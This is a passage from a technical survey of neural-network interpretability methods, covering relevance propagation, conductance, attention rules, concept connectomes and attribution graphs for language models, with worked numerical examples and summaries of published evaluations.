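where a_i is the unit's activation, w_ij is the weight that connects it to unit j in the layer above, and k runs over all the units that feed into j. For each j the fractions add up to 1, so the relevances in every layer have the same total, which is the output score. This is the conservation property. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to electric current, which splits at the junctions of a circuit without any being lost. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

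For the input (2, 1), the tiny network from the opening section computes 2·3 − 1 = 5, so the two intermediate units receive relevances of 6 and −1. The first unit computes the sum 2 + 1, so x1 receives two thirds of its 6 and x2 receives one third. The second computes the difference 2 − 1 = 1, so the fractions are 2 and −1. Multiplying them by the unit's relevance of −1 gives −2 for x1 and +1 for x2.

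| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 (the sum) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through h2 (the difference) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The bottom row is an input-level explanation, and it would be the same for a network that computed x1 + 3·x2 in a single step. The other rows show that the 2 for x1 comes from adding 4 and −2. A larger x1 raises the answer through the sum and lowers it through the difference.

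The scores for the intermediate units exactly match the ablation in the opening section, where removing h2 raised the answer by 1, because the last step is a weighted sum. The scores for the inputs match less well. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the answer from 5 to 2, a change of 3, but the relevance of x1 is 2. They differ because the ReLU switches h2 off along the way. Conservation doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since giving each input 2.5 would also conserve the total.

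The basic rule can also fail numerically. For the input (2, 1.99), the contributions to h2 are 2 and −1.99, which sum to only 0.01, so the fractions are 200 and −199. If the two inputs are equal, the rule divides by zero. A common variant, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the fractions shrink to about 18 and −18, but they add up to only 0.09, so h2 passes on 9% of its relevance and the rest is lost. A smaller ε loses less, and *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) used 0.001. Relevance is also lost in layers that add a constant, because the constant receives a share but has no inputs to pass it on to.

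### One concept at a time

An image heatmap shows only the bottom row of such a table, with one number per pixel. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recovers the other rows by restricting the backward pass. At a chosen layer, the method keeps the relevance of the units that represent one concept, sets the rest to zero, and continues down as usual. In the tiny network, keeping only h1 gives the first row, (4, 2), and keeping only h2 gives the second, (−2, 1).

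In image classifiers, each channel is treated as one concept and given a name based on example pictures. The ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlights the bird's head, but heatmaps for other birds do too. Separate heatmaps for individual channels show a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head, and two "dots" channels on the body. Adding up the relevance in each map shows that the dotted texture counted most.

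The same procedure can trace relevance from one channel to the channels below it. For a photograph of a bee-eater, it traced a channel that seems to represent an animal on a branch back to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The attribution graphs in the next section extend this idea to whole networks.

Relevance can differ sharply from activation. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons and keys and looked redundant. When the network recognised a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Achtibat and colleagues therefore choose the example pictures for a channel by relevance instead of activation, so that the pictures show what the network uses the channel for.

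In another case, the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. The most relevant channels there responded to white strokes in written characters. Switching off 20 of them, one after another, showed that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't necessary. One of these channels was also relevant for whistles, mops and screws, whose training photographs contained similar watermarks. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting it might make the network worse at recognising other classes.

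All this assumes that a channel represents one concept. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together, and if a channel is polysemantic, its map will mix the concepts it represents.

### Conductance

Conductance also divides a score among intermediate units, but it measures a change from a starting point. It builds on integrated gradients, a way of scoring inputs that moves gradually from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x. At each point on the way, it records how sensitive the output F is to each input:

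IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)·∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) used the chain rule to split this quantity by the intermediate unit it passes through. Summed over the inputs, the conductance of a unit h is

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(dh/dα) dα

To compute a unit's conductance, we multiply the change in the unit by the output's sensitivity to that unit at each small step along the path, then add up the products. The conductances of all the units in any one layer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

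With (0, 0) as the baseline, conductance gives the units of the tiny network scores of 6 and −1, the same as LRP. With (0, 2) as the baseline, for which the network outputs 4, the scores are 2 and −1. These scores explain why the output is 5 instead of 4, so the baseline has to be stated with any explanation based on conductance.

The path matters when a network saturates. Suppose a unit doubles its input, and the output equals the unit's value up to a maximum of 1. At an input of 1, small changes have no effect on the output, so a score based on the local gradient is 0. Conductance also includes the first half of the path, where the output is still rising, so it gives the unit a score of 1.

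Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and measured how far the score fell when they removed each one. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with this fall, compared with 0.07 for activation. A simpler measure, activation times gradient, reached 0.92, but they argue that the test favours it because removing one filter at a time resembles measuring a gradient. They also used each measure to choose filters, then trained a small classifier on those filters to distinguish five kinds of object. With five filters, accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty, it was 88% and 84%.

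Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters changed the predicted label. This is a small number, but the paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for activation times gradient. In a network that judges the sentiment of reviews, filters with high conductance for "not bad" also responded mainly to negation in other sentences. Three filters with high conductance for "not good" were less specific, and also responded to wording that weakens a statement and to some unrelated sentences.

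The original implementation of conductance was slow, so the image test stopped at 100 photographs. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance equals integrated gradients computed directly on the intermediate layer, along the path its activations take. This calculation runs on standard software. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied conductance to a transformer that ranks search results.

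### Gates and attention

The basic rule covers weighted sums, but many networks also multiply activations together. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended LRP to these networks by giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) defends this choice by arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves.

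*Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (2018) argues that the rule still accounts for the gate, because the gate's value has already affected how relevance was divided one step higher. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, and the output adds the resulting 2 to a 3 from elsewhere. The signal then receives 2 of the output's 5 units of relevance. If the gate were 0.25, the product would be 1 and the signal would receive only 1 unit.

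Attention poses the same problem. An attention head multiplies each earlier token's value vector by a weight and sums the results. To get the weights, the head compares a query vector with each token's key vector and applies a softmax to the resulting scores. In 2022, Ali and others treated the attention weights as constants, a method now called CP-LRP. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that this is the gate rule again. Ali and others also treated the rescaling of the residual stream as division by a constant.

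CP-LRP can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another, since the weights receive no relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. They then pass the weights' half back through the softmax with the rule

R(z_i) = z_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j)

where z_i is the score for token i, s_i is its attention weight, and R_i is the relevance of that weight.

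For example, suppose a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values 4 and 8, so its output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. If the scores were 1.1 and 0, the softmax rule turns the weights' relevance into −0.41 for the first score and 0 for the second. The negative sign is correct because equal scores would have produced the average of the values, 6, so preferring the first token lowered the output. But 2.5 units of relevance went into the softmax and −0.41 came out. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden constant, because a softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

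AttnLRP gives every neuron a relevance score. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues found a relevant neuron that responded to words about cold. They changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching that neuron off and activating neurons for dry climates or for sweets. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) earlier stopped the backward pass at an intermediate layer to score whole attention heads.

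Some transformers add a vector for each token's position to its embedding, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that leaving out the relevance of these vectors breaks conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic mathematical operations, so researchers don't have to write new ones for each model design. Its rules covered all but one of 31,465 operations in 15 models. This shows only that LRP runs on those models, not that its scores are faithful.

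### Tests on transformers

Arras and colleagues describe earlier comparisons in which LRP, AttnLRP and a related method, ALTI-Logit, each performed best when it was the new method. More recent tests give less consistent results.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared relevance with the effect of removing one token at a time from the input to BERT, which they had trained to judge the sentiment of short sentences and long film reviews. They also ran a deletion test, which measures how much higher the model's score stays when the least relevant tokens are removed first than when the most relevant ones are. A larger gap is better.

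| Method | Correlation with removal, sentences | Correlation with removal, reviews | Deletion gap, sentences | Deletion gap, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention weights multiplied across layers | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

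Both versions of LRP clearly beat the other two methods. You et al. conclude from the first column that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. The rule relies on a local approximation around the current attention scores, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. Switching the rule off in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12.

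The correlations are low even for CP-LRP, but removing single tokens isn't a perfect standard. On the reviews, both versions of LRP did about twice as well in the deletion test as the removal scores. A long review may praise a film in five places. Deleting any one of them changes the prediction little, even though together they determine it, whereas LRP can divide the relevance among all five.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested LRP on three transformers that process gene activity in individual cells. The paper ranked genes by relevance in one set of cells and masked those genes in other cells. LRP was the most faithful method on all three models. But the paper used the same evaluation to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model, which favours a method with many settings.

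### How much depends on the rule

The need to choose rules is also the main objection to LRP. Montavon and colleagues recommend a rule for image classifiers, called α1β0, that ignores negative weights and divides relevance among the positive contributions only. In the tiny network, this rule gives all 5 units of relevance to h1 and none to h2. Input x1 then gets 3.33 and x2 gets 1.67, so x1 is the more important input, whereas under the basic rule it was x2. Another of their rules, α2β1, gives h1 a relevance of 10 and h2 a relevance of −5, though the total is 5 in every case.

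There are still reasons to prefer α1β0. Montavon and colleagues use a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. For the inputs 2.01 and 2, the basic rule gives all the relevance to the first, and if the first falls to 1.99, all the relevance jumps to the second. With α1β0, the scores are 1.01 and 1, and they change smoothly as the first input falls below the second. α1β0 also follows from a mathematical approximation of each layer, the deep Taylor decomposition. But in this example it gives nearly half the relevance to the second number, even though deleting that number wouldn't change the output.

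Montavon and colleagues suggest trying several rules and keeping the one whose most relevant pixels lower the score fastest when removed. This at least bases the choice on a measurement rather than taste, although they note that the result depends partly on how the pixels are removed. *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers* warns that such tests can fail to distinguish random explanations from sensible ones.

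LRP can give different answers for the same function, depending on how a programmer groups the steps. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and AttnLRP's rule, which divides relevance equally between the two inputs to each multiplication. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6, even though setting any of the three numbers to zero would make the product zero. You et al. also built two attention networks without a softmax, which had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. But the integrated gradients scores were inaccurate, since their correlation with the effect of removing pixels was −0.37.

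LRP's scores can depend on how a network's computation is divided into steps. In image classifiers, researchers reduce this problem by merging certain neighbouring layers before they apply LRP, and You et al. propose treating larger blocks of an attention layer as single steps. Some dependence on the steps is desirable when explaining a network's internals, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. That is a good reason for the intermediate scores to differ, but a weaker reason for the input scores to change when the only difference is how the factors of a product are grouped.

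### Randomising the later layers

In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed a basic check on heatmaps that explain a network's decisions about images. The check replaces the trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing how the randomized layers contributed to the decision.

The α1β0 rule can fail this test. Suppose we change the tiny network's output from 2·h1 − h2 to 2·h1 − 3·h2, so that the answer for (2, 1) falls from 5 to 3. Under the basic rule, the input scores change from (2, 3) to (−2, 5). Under α1β0, they change from (3.33, 1.67) to (2, 1), but their ratio stays two to one. Heatmaps usually show relative values, so the heatmaps before and after the change would be identical.

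Depth makes this worse, because repeatedly dividing relevance into positive shares evens it out. In a network with two units per layer, for example, each unit might pass 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely at the first unit is then split 60–40 after one layer, 52–48 after two and 50.4–49.6 after three. If it starts at the second unit, the figures are reversed. After three layers, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started, and so hardly depends on the layers above. Allowing negative shares can preserve the difference between the two starting points.

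One reply is that a heatmap should stay partly the same in this test. Randomising the last layer leaves the activations below it unchanged, and a unit with a large activation will probably contribute a lot to the output whatever its new weight is. Some similarity between the maps before and after therefore doesn't prove that the method is faulty. This argument doesn't justify a map that stays exactly the same when the answer changes, as in the tiny network.

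A stronger reply is that the fault comes from rules that discard negative contributions, and LRP doesn't require them. Montavon and colleagues recommend switching to α2β1 when evidence against a prediction matters. In language models, AttnLRP handles weighted sums with the ε-rule, which keeps both positive and negative contributions.

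## Connecting concepts in one layer to concepts in the next

Relevance propagation scores every unit in every layer, but a reader can't tell from a score what the unit represents. To explain a label as "wheels and asphalt make a wheel on a road, which suggests a tow truck", researchers need named concepts at each layer and a measure of how each one affects the concepts above it. These form a graph with concepts as nodes and effects as edges.

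Researchers made early attempts to connect concepts across layers in feed-forward networks. YASENN, from 2018, grouped inputs by the sequence of activations they produced across the layers and then described each group. CHAIN, from 2020, explained a concept in a deep layer of an image classifier through simpler concepts in shallower layers.

### The Visual Concept Connectome

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build such a graph for one class of pictures without choosing the concepts in advance. They start with 50 photographs of the class and a selection of layers:

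1. Divide each photograph into regions. At the highest selected layer, a clustering algorithm groups positions that have similar activations. The activations of the next layer down divide each region further, and so on.
2. Find the concepts at each layer. Cut out every region, blank the rest of the picture, run the result through the network up to that layer, and average the activation over all positions. Regions with similar averages form a cluster, and the centre of each cluster is a concept.
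3. Measure the connections. For an earlier concept, train a linear probe to tell its regions from random pictures, and take the direction v in which the probe's score rises. For each region of a later concept, test whether a small step along v at the earlier layer brings the later activation closer to the later concept's centre q.

Written out, the test is

−∇‖g(h) − q‖ · v > 0

where h is the region's activation at the earlier layer and g is the part of the network between the two layers. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but its explanation requires one.) The weight of the edge is the share of regions that pass. If a later concept has 40 regions and 34 pass, the weight is 0.85. Kowal and colleagues discard edges that a statistical test can't distinguish from 0.5, the value expected by chance. The weight shows how consistently one concept promotes another, not how strongly,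 because a tiny effect in 34 regions counts as much as a large one.

In a VGG-16 network, the graph for tow trucks connects wheels and patches of asphalt at the eighth layer to wheels on a road at the ninth. At the last convolutional layer, the trucks and their surroundings both strongly influence the label. This pattern was typical across three networks of different designs. The number of concepts per class peaked at about 20, roughly 30% to 40% of the way through the layers, and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background.

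Kowal and colleagues checked the concepts by pushing activations away from them, which lowered accuracy faster than pushing in random directions. They checked the edges by averaging the weights along all paths from each concept to the label. Concepts with higher averages tended to be those whose regions, shown to the network on their own, gave the class a higher score. This supports the weights as a whole but doesn't test any single edge. Showing that wheels contribute to "wheel on a road" would require removing the wheel concept at layer 8 and measuring the effect on "wheel on a road" at layer 9.

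The graph describes a class, so explaining a single mistake takes an extra step. When ResNet-50 labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues built graphs for both classes and found the closest concept to each part of the picture. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four selected layers onward, the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. The researchers say only that this may have caused the error. Covering the hood and running the classifier again would be a simple test.

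A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers takes about 36 hours. The result depends on which layers the user selects and on how the algorithm chooses the number of regions.

### Transitions between concepts on a list

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) started instead from a list of concepts that people wrote and sorted by level. The list for handwritten digits has 21 entries, including strokes, shapes such as "cornered", and the digits themselves. They trained small convolutional networks of three and five layers, each with an added module that scores how relevant every concept on the list is to a picture. To see which concepts a filter (one of a layer's pattern detectors) responds to, they overlaid the input with an image of the pattern that activates it most strongly, ran the combined picture through the network,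 and recorded the scores.

Over many pictures, each filter gets a series of scores for each concept. Mu and colleagues then compare filters in neighbouring layers. If ρ_ij is the rank correlation between concept i at the first filter and concept j at the second, the transition matrix is

T_ij = |ρ_ij| / Σ_k |ρ_ik|

Each row of T adds up to 1, so T_ij is read as the probability that concept i turns into concept j. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" led to "cornered shape", which led to "digit 7".

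The matrix leaves out the strength and sign of the correlations. Correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but so do 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, or the same numbers with minus signs. Two scores can also rise together because of what is in the picture. Sevens have corners, so a picture of a 7 raises both scores whether or not one filter passes anything to the other. This may be why the most common pathways on the digits were "bidirectional", with some links from simple concepts to complex ones and others from complex to simple. Mu and colleagues suggest that the levels refine each other, but correlations have no direction, so they would produce both kinds of link even if the levels don't.

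They did test the pathways, by setting the weights between connected filters to zero. The accuracy of the digit network, which tells odd digits from even ones, fell to about 50%, or chance, as the share of removed connections approached 30%. After they removed nearly 95% of the connections outside the pathways, accuracy was still about 60%. The pathways therefore include weights that matter for accuracy, though this doesn't show that those weights carry the named concepts.

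On the second task, telling carnivores from herbivores, cutting the pathways lowered accuracy to as low as 40%, while other kinds of pruning lowered it only to about 60%. Mu and colleagues take the fall below chance as a sign that they had disrupted the network's semantic structure. However, the data had a 60–40 split between the two answers, so a broken network that gives every picture the same answer would score either 60% or 40%.

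### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs do something similar for language models, but for a single prompt and with features that nobody lists beforehand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. It has seven steps:

1. Train a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activation it receives, it predicts what the MLP would output for that activation, so it can take the MLP's place.
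2. Run the original model on the prompt, and freeze its attention weights and rescaling factors at the values from this run.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add an error term that makes up the difference. The substitute model now produces exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and to the output.
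5. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
6. Name the remaining features, mainly from the texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role.
7. Change a group of features in the original model, and check whether later groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

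a_l = JumpReLU(E_l·x_l) and ŷ_l = D_{1→l}·a_1 + … + D_{l→l}·a_l

Here x_l is the stream that the MLP at layer l reads, a_l is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

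With the MLPs replaced and attention frozen, everything between two features is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is then a simple product,

edge(s→t) = a_s·w_st

where a_s is the strength of s, and w_st adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads, through the stream and the frozen attention heads. All the edges into t add up to its value before the threshold.

For example, suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature (a strength of 6 times a weight of 0.5), 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from an error term. Its value is 4. To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and convert the edges into shares, here 50%, 33% and 17%. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" by this route is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For routes of every length, they put all the shares in a matrix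 N and compute

B = N + N² + N³ + …

in which each further power covers routes that are one step longer. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 of the edges.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the introductory example asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". After grouping, the main part of the graph is small:

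- "Dallas" activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the score for the token "Austin".

A shortcut also links "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas", so the model seems to work out the answer in two steps while also partly recalling it in one step.

The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

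In the most direct test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that weren't US states also worked, but the replacement features had to be activated more strongly.

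The interventions hold features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, which prevents any indirect effects before that layer. The results for those earlier layers were therefore bound to agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

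Nanda's alternative explanation for swapped concepts, from the section on lenses, also applies here because the "Texas" and "capital" features together could favour Austin without a separate step that looks up the capital. The model would still have to get from Dallas to something Texan first, and the effect of inhibiting "Dallas" is evidence that it does.

### Graphs that are not chains

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph divides into parallel paths. One computes the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and others estimate the size of the total. The paths combine only near the end to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 would. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although by the same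 logic the answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

Addition also allows a rare check on feature names, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects totals ending in 5 when they looked only at ordinary texts. They expect worse mistakes with vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

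A third graph, for the couplet about a carrot from the section on verbalizers, connects features across positions in the text as well as across layers. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promote "rabbit" as the last word. When the researchers replaced these features with one for "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

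### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The error terms give a more precise measure of what is missing. They have no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, for a smaller model with 18 layers, features and prompt tokens provided 80% of the input to the influential nodes. But they could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the other 39% came from error terms. The 61% is lower than the 80% because gaps accumulate along a path. For example, if each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64% and four for 41%.

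Pruning leaves out more. For one prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Nodes kept | Share of important input explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Without the error terms and the frozen attention, the substitute model is much less accurate. Even with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that excluded easy tokens.

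An error-free graph could still describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs but may compute them differently. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), and the differences grew with every further layer. The graph did better at predicting which features affect which others, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between its influence scores and the effects of ablation.

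Some prompts defeat the method altogether:

- Frozen attention hides how the model chose where to look. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" comes up again, the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model found it by looking for what followed "Aunt" the first time. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph similarly omits how it recognised the right option.
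- Error terms take over on unusual text. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
- Inactive features don't appear. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names switch off. To explain why the model invented an answer, someone has to know why these features were silent.
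- Features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them.

CP-LRP, described in the last section, has the same blind spot because it also freezes attention. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues propose attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the query token and one at the key token, although the number of pairs grows very quickly.

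Later work has made the method easier for others to use and check. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds the graphs for popular open models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since collaborated on replications and extensions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied how a model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, a task that others had already partly explained in GPT-2. Such tasks let researchers compare a graph with an account obtained by other means. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on a high-end graphics processor for an open model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

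Another approach is to change the model itself. Researchers have trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. These models have more readable circuits but less capacity.

### Describing a stack of layers in words

Attribution graphs still need a person to name the features and group them. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, tries to get a description directly, by adapting the natural language autoencoder. In a natural language transcoder, the verbalizer receives the difference between the residual stream after a stack of layers and the stream before it,

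Δ = h_M − h_N

and writes a few sentences about it. The reconstructor then has to rebuild Δ from those sentences alone.

In the first experiment, the stack was all 24 layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model. For the warm start, another language model wrote two or three points about each Δ, covering what the layers had strengthened or suppressed and what next token they were preparing for. That model was given the text and the logit lens's readings before and after the stack, whereas the verbalizer receives only Δ. Reinforcement learning raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.119 to 0.503, and the share of cases in which the reconstruction preserved the model's top next-token prediction rose from 11.9% to 29.5%.

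Hao then judged 100 descriptions by two criteria, whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether the claims about promoted and suppressed tokens were correct:

| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Continuation implausible | 28 | 24 |

Forty-eight descriptions met the first criterion and 48 met the second. If the two criteria were unrelated, about 23 descriptions would meet both, so a plausible description was no more likely than an implausible one to be right about the tokens. The descriptions were best when few continuations made sense, as after "ranks" in "ranks of 1A athletics". They often got the general topic right but named the wrong person, number or date.

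This is one early run on a very small model, and Hao plans to repeat it on one with 7 billion parameters. Even in a larger model, though, Δ would record only the net change. If layer 10 writes "spider" into the stream and layer 20 erases it after use, Δ won't include it. Over the whole model, Δ is also close to a description of the final prediction, because the stream starts out as little more than the current token. To describe a sequence of steps, the method would have to work on several shorter stacks in turn. Unlike other transcoders, it also doesn't predict a stack's output from its input, so a description can score well by identifying the change without explaining how the layers produced it.

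### Training concepts into several layers

Researchers can avoid some of this searching by deciding during training which concepts belong at which depth. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as "white body" and "orange legs", and then derives the label from those attributes alone. Most such models have a single bottleneck just before the label.

*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains an image classifier to recognize attributes at several depths. The method arranges sets of attributes by how many classes share them. Dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", while only cats and tigers also share "feline", so the first set is more general. The classifier learns general sets in early blocks of layers and specific ones in later blocks.

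To match sets to blocks, the researchers sort each block's activations into as many clusters as there are classes, then calculate the average number of classes per cluster. If the sets at one level of the hierarchy cover four classes on average, they assign that level to the first block whose clusters average four classes or fewer. Each chosen block gets its own attribute predictor and classifier. An early block might use "whiskers" and "fur" to narrow the options to cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and a later one might use "domesticated" to leave cats and dogs.

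Vemuri and colleagues report that correcting attributes by hand is more effective in their models than in ordinary bottleneck models. This is useful evidence about whether later blocks use the attributes. Training a block to predict "fur" guarantees only that the block contains the information, and as with probes, later blocks may not use it.

A hierarchy of concepts doesn't always follow the order of the layers. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses one set of concepts to identify a dog and a more specific set to identify a border collie. Human judges found its explanations clearer than those of an earlier model. But both sets are computed from the same final features of the network, so the two levels of detail in the explanation don't correspond to successive stages of the computation.

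### Several graphs for one answer

Two graphs can fit the same behaviour equally well but show different steps. Ameisen and colleagues found this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. In the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, Copenhagen features in a single early layer replaced all seven. The first graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the second could not show.

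In a simplified case, suppose a model goes from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" at layer 5 and from "Denmark" to "krone" at layer 9. A cross-layer feature for "Copenhagen" could write both "Denmark" and "krone" by itself. If the training texts never separate the city from its country, this feature reproduces every activation exactly, even though its graph has one step where the model has two. Further training on such texts would not correct the graph.

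Transcoders are only one source of variety. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points share only some of their features, and different people may group the same features in different ways. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number of regions differently could give a different connectome.

The usual reply is that interventions can decide between the candidates. In the Copenhagen example, the two-step graph predicts that removing "Denmark" after layer 5 would eliminate "krone", while the one-step graph predicts that "krone" would remain. This works when the graphs make different predictions and the test is fine enough to tell them apart, but current tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. They admit that their graphs make much more detailed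 predictions than these tests can check.

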